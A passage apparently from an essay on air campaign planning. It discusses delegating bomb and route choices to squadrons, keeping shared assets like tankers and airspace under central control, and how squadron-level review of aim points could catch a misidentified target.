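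Delegation therefore suits a squadron's choice of bombs and routes much better than it suits tankers, jammers and shared airspace. A late change to those shared resources can also disrupt missions far away, so the central staff would keep responsibility for some of the entries that are hardest to check.

A smaller order would not correct a wrong target by itself. If headquarters ordered a squadron to destroy a barracks that had become a school, the squadron would start with the same false description. But a squadron that had to choose its own aim points would have to study the building, and with a recent photograph it might see the fence. It would need enough time to look and a quick way to tell headquarters that the target was wrong.
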